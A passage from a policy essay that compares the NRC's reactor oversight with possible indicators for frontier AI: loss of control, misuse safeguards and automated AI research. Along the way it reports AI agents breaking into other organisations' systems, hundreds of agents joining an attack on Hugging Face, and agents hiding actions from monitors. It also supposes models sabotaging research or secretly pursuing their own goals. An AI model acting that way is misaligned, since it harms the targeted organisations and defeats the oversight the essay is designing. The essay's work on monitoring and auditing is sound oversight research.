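The NRC tests for trends in precursors over ten years, in a fleet that changes slowly, yet it found a statistically significant trend in only one of nine groups, a decline at boiling-water reactors. The 16 precursors involving emergency generators in the last three years equalled the programme's record but did not establish an upward trend over the decade.

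AI developers have much less time to collect incident data on each model. Suppose one model has 10 serious incidents before its developer replaces it, and its successor has 15 over the same number of agent-hours. If the two models were equally safe, a gap at least that large would arise about 42% of the time. The developer may retire both models before enough incidents accumulate to show whether one is safer.

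A trend across several models is evidence about the developer, such as whether its training and safeguards are improving, but it is much weaker evidence about the next model, which may have new skills and wider permissions. A reactor's standby equipment index covers 12 quarters, and an AI developer might go through half a dozen models in that time. Developers could restart the count with each model and run the same tests on the old and new models side by side, so that at least one comparison isn't affected by changes in the tests.

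Even the replacement date can be unclear. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies use many short-lived variants internally, and that small changes can add up to a much riskier system. They therefore recommend a quarterly report even when no single change seems to justify one.

### Three million quiet hours

If loss of control never happens, a developer might hope to show from the quiet record alone that it is rare. Suppose events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per agent-hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn equals about 3, so after n hours without an event:

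95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that the rate is below one in a million agent-hours, a developer needs 3 million agent-hours without an event. Anthropic has reported running 30,000 agents, which would log that many in just over four days if they all worked at once. The 95 reactors in the NRC's programme would need about 3.6 years to log 3 million reactor-hours.

But for a company of that size, a bound of one event per million hours would still allow 263 events a year, because 30,000 agents running all year would work about 263 million hours. Adding agents doesn't lower the yearly bound, because they create new chances for an event as fast as they produce evidence. After T years without an event, the bound on the company's yearly number of events is 3 ÷ T, however many agents it runs. A developer would need 300 years without an event to show a yearly rate below 1 in 100.

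This is why other industries don't rely on operating time without failures either. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in a billion flight-hours would take 3 billion flight-hours without that failure. Aircraft makers can't fly a new design for that long before selling it, so they analyse how its parts could fail and how those failures could combine.

The assumptions behind the bound are also weak for AI.

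- **Missed events.** If monitors would catch only a fifth of events, the developer needs 15 million hours for the same bound. If the agents hide what they do, the share caught may be close to zero, and the quiet hours then prove almost nothing.
- **Correlated agents.** Copies of one model given similar tasks will tend to make the same mistakes. If 30,000 agents fell into 30 groups whose members always acted alike, 100 hours would be worth only 3,000 independent hours, and the bound would be 1 in 1,000. The attack on Hugging Face, which hundreds of agents joined, shows that agents can act together.
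- **Changing models.** Hours worked by last quarter's model say little about this quarter's. The rate may also jump when a developer gives the same model a new tool or wider permissions.

The hours are still worth recording, because an event would be more informative than a clean record. An event in the first 3 million hours would show that the rate is probably not far below one in a million, and that developers who had claimed a much lower rate were probably wrong.

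### Evaluators inside the companies

Under the NRC's rule, inspectors cover any subject that has no indicator. The agency stations resident inspectors at the plants it regulates, where they can watch the work and ask questions on any day.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar promise. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever others did. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). By early October neither company appeared to have published who the evaluators would be, what they could see, or whether they could publish findings the company disliked.

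These terms will determine how much the evaluators resemble inspectors. An NRC inspector has a legal right of access, and the agency can order a plant to shut down. A company that invites evaluators can presumably also end their access. The White House accord that both companies signed on 29 September provides for an external auditor, but the accord is also voluntary.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance that an audit can give, and say the top two are not yet feasible. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies or promote audits, so they have an interest in more auditing, but their statement that the strongest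 forms aren't feasible yet runs against that interest. For loss of control, auditors would also have to rule out deception by the model, which could mislead the company's staff too.

Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. They propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, examine major changes when they happen, and use automated monitoring for the rest.

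This supports continuous supervision, in which a regulator permanently assigns staff to one company and lets them request any information at any time. Much of the danger of loss of control arises while companies train and use models internally, so an inspection timed to a public release could come too late. Inspectors who choose what to look at are also harder to prepare for than a fixed questionnaire. Few companies work at the frontier, so the staffing would be manageable. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank groups, and a similar effort for five AI companies would take about 100 people.

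The main drawback is capture, since inspectors who spend years with one company may come to share its outlook or hope for a job there. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the industry. Rotating inspectors between companies would also help, but would sacrifice some of the knowledge that makes permanent staff useful. Supervisors would still depend on the company for most of their information, since no regulator could read all the logs.

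### Safety cases

Inspectors need a set of claims to check the developer against. Delaney and colleagues recommend a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. For internal models, the developer would make separate arguments about misbehaving models and human insiders, each covering means, motive and opportunity. It would also have to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion.

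A safety case suits a fast-changing system better than a yearly report because specific events can invalidate it. If the risk from any of the three factors rises, or an unexpected serious incident occurs, the developer should update the case within 14 days. A regulator could track the share of updates that arrive on time, much as the NRC tracks emergency notifications. This would be a routine indicator, but it would measure only how quickly the developer reconsiders its argument. A system whose safety case is no longer valid could also do a lot of harm before the update is due, so the rules should specify whether it stays in use in the meantime.

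The standard of proof is a weaker point. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to show that a model adds little risk compared with AI systems the public can already use. If a company releases ten models in turn and each raises that risk by 10%, the baseline will end up 2.6 times as high, even though every model passed. The NRC also grades increases in risk, but a plant's baseline doesn't rise when a neighbouring plant becomes less safe.

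In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. Now that companies work under time pressure and AI can write the documents, a convincing case may exist without anyone understanding the system. They propose that whoever decides on a deployment should also have to show that they can explain the case's argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and say what they don't understand.

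The method has been worked through for an imaginary robotics company whose coding agent might secretly pursue its own goals, but its tests have not yet been tried on real decision-makers. The concern is well founded, since inspectors at Davis-Besse saw the warning signs without understanding them.

### No routine indicator

Loss of control has no routine indicator. An AI system's permissions can be partly measured, and capability and honesty scores can be collected each quarter, but no accepted method converts any of these measurements into a probability of losing control. Too few incidents have been recorded to estimate failure rates.

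Oversight would therefore have to rely mostly on inspectors. They could read randomly chosen sessions, run tests that the developer has not seen, and compare the access agents use with the access staff gave them. They could also order a company to halt all its agents without notice and time how long it takes, because the ability to stop the systems is the part of control that inspectors can test directly.

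## Misuse and automated AI research: risks that fit no cornerstone

In misuse, a user asks for something dangerous and the model, working normally, provides it. No agent has to escape, no weights have to be stolen and no barrier has to break. The closest NRC cornerstone is probably public radiation safety, which also concerns normal operation, since every running plant releases small amounts of radioactive material into the air and water.

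### Two counts of control failures

The public cornerstone has one indicator, which counts effluent occurrences. An effluent occurrence is a release of liquid or gas from a plant that exceeds one of five dose thresholds set by the NRC.

| Release | Type of dose | Value per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid | Whole body | 1.5 millirem |
| Liquid | Any organ | 5 millirem |
| Gas | Gamma radiation | 5 millirad |
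| Gas | Beta radiation | 10 millirad |
| Gas | Organs, from iodine, tritium and particles | 7.5 millirem |

A rad measures the energy that radiation deposits, and a rem adjusts this for the effect on the body. A chest X-ray typically gives about 10 millirem, according to KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*. The indicator turns white above one occurrence in four quarters and yellow above three.

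The occupational indicator counts three kinds of event over four quarters: lapses in controlling areas where the dose rate exceeds 1 rem an hour, lapses in controlling areas with even higher rates, and unintended exposures. It turns white above two events and yellow above five. Staff originally planned to count over 12 quarters with thresholds of five and eleven, but shortened the period and lowered the thresholds in March 2000 after seeing newer data.

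Neither indicator has a red band. A panel from the NRC and the industry agreed on both sets of thresholds after reviewing past events. According to the NRC, staff then compared the indicators with their own opinions of the plants. None of the six plants they considered good at effluent control entered the white band, and only four of the eleven they considered poor did. The effluent indicator therefore rarely flags a good plant but misses most of the poor ones.

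Nuclear plants generally do very well on routine releases, but the staff kept the indicator on the principle that a good record is no reason to stop measuring. The same principle would justify tracking AI misuse before anyone has used AI to cause a catastrophe.

Inspectors check what the indicators do not measure. Under the NRC's *Radiation Safety* (2026), a procedure in force since 1 July, they check the operator's monitoring of the environment around the plant and the handling, storage and transport of solid radioactive material.

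### From a dose to a risk of cancer

Operators can count releases against a dose because the NRC can convert a dose into a risk. In the radiation rule that it proposed in July 2026, the NRC uses a coefficient of 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 people for each rem:

added risk of fatal cancer = yearly dose in rem × years of exposure × 0.0005

Receiving 10 millirem a year for 70 years would add 3.5 in 10,000 to a person's risk of dying of cancer, and 25 millirem a year would add almost 9 in 10,000. About 2,000 in every 10,000 people die of cancer anyway. By the same formula, a single quarter at the 1.5 millirem value in the table adds less than one in a million.

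The two yearly doses come from a dispute over the rule. The NRC wants to raise its constraint on effluents from 10 to 25 millirem a year, while leaving the limit for the public at 100. It also wants to drop the principle that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which it considers too subjective. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that people would receive higher doses so that the industry could save money.

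Both sides still accept the linear model, in which risk rises in proportion to dose with no safe minimum. An executive order had told the NRC to reconsider it. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support a threshold below which radiation is categorically safe, and kept a linear model as the best available, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). Lyman agrees that risk is proportional to dose, as The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) reports. The model is uncertain at low doses because it extrapolates from much higher ones, but since both sides accept it, their dispute is about how much added risk is acceptable.

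### Why AI outputs have no dose

Misuse resembles a routine release from a reactor in some ways. When customers use a model on its developer's servers, the developer controls the outlet for every answer and can record what goes out. The counterpart of an effluent occurrence would be a harmful answer that got past the model's safeguards.

But nobody can convert a count of such answers into an estimate of harm. If 10,000 people each receive 10 millirem, the formula predicts 0.05 fatal cancers among them, whoever they are. If 10,000 people each get a model to answer a forbidden question about toxic chemicals, the harm depends almost entirely on who they are. It may be zero if they are all curious students, or thousands of deaths if one of them belongs to a competent group that lacked only that answer. A developer can count the answers but rarely knows which case applies.

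The NRC calculates the dose to a hypothetical person with the greatest possible exposure, so it doesn't need to know who lives near a plant. The equivalent for AI would be the most capable malicious user. Developers hire testers to play this role, but a malicious user's skill and resources have no obvious upper limit, whereas radiation exposure depends on facts such as where a person lives and what they eat.

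Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own machines, and the developer can't see the questions or the answers.

The occupational indicator is a closer match. It counts lapses in controlling access to dangerous parts of a plant, to protect workers. Delaney and colleagues note that AI companies keep versions of their models without the usual safety filters for internal work. A developer could count the times someone used such a version without authorisation, which would help protect the public from misuse by its workers.

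AI safety frameworks have no equivalent of a dose limit, so they rely on something like ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"). Under these frameworks, a company is expected to reduce the risk of misuse as far as it thinks reasonable. The NRC can propose dropping ALARA because its numerical limits would remain, but an AI regulator that dropped the corresponding duty would have no limit left to enforce.

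### A trial with 153 novices

One part of the missing relation is uplift, the amount by which a model's help raises a person's chance of success. A randomized trial published in February 2026 measured it directly for laboratory work, with 153 novices. Of those who had AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who did not.

These percentages are consistent with 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76. The trial found no sign that AI helped, but with nine successes in total it could not have ruled out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about a fifth to almost three. Researchers would need more than 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of a 6.6% success rate.

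Repeating a trial of that size every quarter would be impractical. Its results would also be out of date when published, as this trial's were, because it tested models from mid-2025 and developers had released better ones by then. The result also applies only to novices. A trained biologist might gain more from a model because they can carry out its advice, or less because they already know it.

Researchers could still use trials to calibrate cheaper tests. If they ran a trial every year or two and gave the same models a standard set of questions, they could begin to estimate how much uplift a given score implies. A single trial gives only one point on the curve of uplift against score, and if the measured effect can't be distinguished from zero, that point provides little information about how steeply uplift rises at higher scores.

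### Benchmarks every quarter

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, has built the closest thing to a routine indicator of misuse risk. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Concordia runs published benchmarks on cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Some measure what a model can do and others measure its safety, for example how often it refuses harmful requests. Each model receives scores for capability and safety, and a Risk Index.

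Over the year before the report, the highest Risk Index any model had reached rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemistry. Models that reason at length before answering scored far higher on capability than others but about the same on safety.

The results on safeguards are the most relevant to misuse.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Models that did well | Models that did badly |
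|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology questions | 40% refused over 80% | 35% refused under 50% |
| SOSBench, biology | Refusing harmful biology questions | 15% refused over 80% | 35% refused under 20% |
| SOSBench, chemistry | Refusing harmful chemistry questions | 30% refused over 80% | 25% refused under 40% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 methods of getting past safeguards | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |

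Outside testing of safeguards against misuse does well on most of the five questions. It gives a count and a denominator, the same outsider tests every developer, and the tests can be repeated each quarter. The failure rates of these safeguards are the most promising indicator for misuse risk.

But a threshold would be hard to choose. The two biology benchmarks are meant to test much the same thing, yet a regulator who required models to refuse 80% of harmful questions would pass 40% of the models on one and 15% on the other. Nothing shows which better predicts real harm. The regulator would have to pick one and keep using it, so that at least the trend over time would be meaningful.

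Concordia's headline figures use the highest index so far, so they can never fall, even if every developer improves. They therefore don't show that the Risk Indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell in three domains. Benchmarks also become less useful for tracking progress as scores approach the maximum. The best score on one test of exploiting software vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7 within a year, so the test could barely measure any improvement the following year.

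In Concordia's first report, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low Risk Indices in all four domains, including loss of control. The following year, agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems. The indices may have been accurate for the models Concordia tested, since the agents involved were newer and some ran with reduced safeguards. But the worst incidents of 2026 happened under these conditions, which benchmarks of public models don't reproduce.

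Benchmarks also don't measure how people use a model. A model that refuses 99% of harmful questions may produce more harmful answers than one that refuses 90%, if people ask it harmful questions twenty times as often. If the second model received 1,000 such questions a month, it would give 100 harmful answers, while the first would receive 20,000 and give 200. A regulator would need developers' own records to learn how many harmful questions people ask.

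### A machine that keeps changing

Automated AI research raises the question of how to oversee a system whose capabilities grow. Reactor regulators rarely face this question because a reactor's licensed design changes little over its life. No cornerstone tracks growth in what a reactor can do, because the NRC controls such growth through licensing. The NRC's description of the programme lists failure to obtain its approval for plant changes among the offences that can still bring a fine.

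AI developers need no approval to make their models more capable, and they increasingly use those models for part of that work. Delaney and colleagues warn that a model could sabotage this work and corrupt the training of its successors, a danger that grows with the wide access and strained oversight already described.

Automated AI research can create conditions for harm without directly causing it, so it is more like an unplanned power change in a reactor than an accident. A good indicator would show whether research is speeding up and whether oversight is keeping pace.

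### Anthropic's index

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first such figure from a developer's own operations. It estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, with people supervising, up from under 1% in February.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a weakness because a model may share the blind spots of the model whose work it rates. Simple misclassification probably doesn't explain the rise, though. The February figure was under 1%, including any human-led work the rater wrongly credited to Claude, so the rate of such errors can't have been much above 1% at that time. If it stayed the same, errors would account for about one of August's 26 points.

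It may have changed. A newer model might rate more generously, or work that people led might have come to look more like Claude's. The company could test this by having people re-rate a random sample without seeing the model's verdict. With a sample of 400, the margin of error around 26% would be about four points, small enough to detect a serious bias. Rating the August work with the February rater would show whether the rater had changed.

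Even with better rating, the index also would not show whether research is speeding up or people are handing it over to Claude. Suppose people led 99 of 100 units of work in February. If they still led 99 units in August and Claude led 35, Claude's share would be 26% and total research would have grown by a third. Claude's share would also be 26% if the total had stayed at 100 and people had led only 74. Publishing the total amount of work alongside the share would distinguish the two cases.

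Anthropic also has conflicting incentives about the result. A high number advertises its product to customers and investors, while a low one would attract less attention from regulators. It is hard to say which incentive is stronger, and the balance may change over time.

### Three values for one model

METR, the evaluation organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures capability from outside. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time skilled people take. This matters for automated research because a model limited to one-hour tasks needs a person to plan the work and connect the pieces, while one that can handle week-long tasks may not.

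In June 2026 METR gave three time-horizon values for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust. It had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A test set with few long tasks can't distinguish well between models that complete nearly every task, and a few surprising results can change the estimate a lot.

Publishing several values is more honest than choosing one, but a threshold needs a single number. METR's measure could provide one, as the reactor index for standby equipment does, if a regulator fixed the method before each test. The regulator would still have to commission longer tasks as models improved, and each new set of tasks would interrupt the trend.

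### Quarterly filings on automation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, has proposed that developers report on automation every quarter. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* adapts the system under which American companies file quarterly accounts with the securities regulator and report major events between filings. The proposal would apply to developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

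Each filing would give the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work in several broad categories of research. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' time the models replaced, would only supplement this figure. Companies would also report how much of the autonomous output people had examined, and whether that review met a defined test of meaningful oversight. The test covers, among other things, whether people can intervene before an AI system's output enters the wider research process, and whether they have time to assess the output given its volume and speed. Companies would have to report any material change between filings separately, within four business days of discovering it.

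The separate report matters because automation can grow quickly. According to Anthropic's index, Claude's share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, a period covered by two quarterly filings. Without the separate report, if a company passed 10% in the first week of a quarter, the government might not learn of it for another three months. ARI leaves the rules of measurement to the regulator, which would have to define a "material change". A numerical threshold, such as a rise of five percentage points since the last filing, would be clearer than the phrase alone.

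ARI would have companies file confidentially, with public summaries only for the category that covers safety, evaluation and oversight. The regulator would also publish periodic reports that combine figures from all the companies. Outsiders could see the industry's overall direction but couldn't compare developers, so the public would learn less than it does about reactors. Companies have a stronger case for secrecy than reactor operators do, since competitors could use the figures to see where a company is concentrating its research.

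ARI's proposal shares some of the NRC's approach to self-reporting. It would penalise knowingly false statements, protect companies that correct their own mistakes in good faith, and never punish a company for a truthful disclosure alone. ARI is an advocacy group, and its proposal would need an act of Congress. Existing rules require less. According to Delaney and colleagues, the EU's code of practice already asks signatories to describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, but the description need not include figures.

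### What an auditor could check

Compute shares look like the easiest figure to audit because companies record which jobs run on which machines, but someone must still decide which jobs count as autonomous. Suppose agents launch 95 small experiments in a month and a person launches five large training runs that use 90% of the computing power. The agents account for 95% of the experiments but 10% of the computing power. If an agent proposed the settings for the large runs and an employee clicked "approve", the company could plausibly report the agents' share of computing power as either 10% or 100%. An auditor would need a rule for such cases, and probably a sample of them to examine each quarter.

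Review rates have the weakness already noted for human review under mitigating systems, that people can approve work without reading it. ARI's test of volume and speed suggests also measuring reviewer time per output. If 200 reviewers each spend ten hours a week on a total of 12,000 code changes, they have an average of ten minutes for each change. If the agents then produce 60,000 changes a week and the reviewers' hours stay the same, the average falls to two minutes, but the company could still report that people had reviewed 100% of the changes. An auditor could check the reported reviewer time against records of when reviewers opened and approved each change.

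| Measure | What an auditor could do | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automation index | Have people re-rate a random sample | Whether "led" would mean the same at another company |
| METR's time horizon | Repeat the test on the same tasks | Results for tasks longer than those in the set |
| Share of computing power | Compare filings with the machines' records | Which jobs count as autonomous |
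| Human review rate | Check review times and plant faults in the work | Whether reviewers understood what they approved |

Under ARI's proposal, the regulator could examine a company's internal records or send an accredited private verifier to do so. No such arrangement exists yet. Of the four measures, only METR's comes from an organisation other than the developer, and it concerns tests rather than the developer's actual use of its models.

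None of the four has an obvious danger level. A company whose models lead 60% of its research could be safer than one at 20% if its reviewers are keeping up. Thresholds on the time left for review are therefore easier to defend than thresholds on automation itself. For example, a regulator might ask questions when the median review time for changes to training code or monitors falls by half in a quarter. That threshold would rest on judgement, but a company can restore review time by hiring reviewers or slowing its agents.

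### Misuse: measurable in part

Misuse can be partly measured. Outside testers can already measure every quarter how often safeguards fail on standard tests, and developers could publish how often safeguards fail in real use, as a share of the harmful requests they detect. Any threshold would have to rest on judgement, since nothing links these rates to harm. Developers would also miss some harmful requests, as they would some unauthorized actions, so they would have to plant test requests and report how many their filters miss.

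Inspectors would cover the rest. They could try to get past the safeguards with methods the developer has not seen, and read a random sample of conversations under strict privacy rules. They would also need to ask police, health authorities and cybersecurity agencies how often a model had helped in the cases they investigated, much as environmental monitoring around a plant looks for radioactive material that has been released. Those agencies could also identify harm from published models, which no developer can observe.

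### Automated research: measurable in part

Automated research can also be measured in part. The best data come from normal operation, including compute records and review logs, and each has a natural denominator. But developers hold the data, no outsider routinely checks them, and companies have no common definition of autonomous work. Anthropic's index shows that a company can produce such a measure, though two readings are too few to treat as a regular series.

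Inspectors would have to judge whether the people in charge still understand the research. They could pick a recent change to a model's training at random and ask the employee who approved it what the change does, why the company made it and what would show that it had gone wrong.
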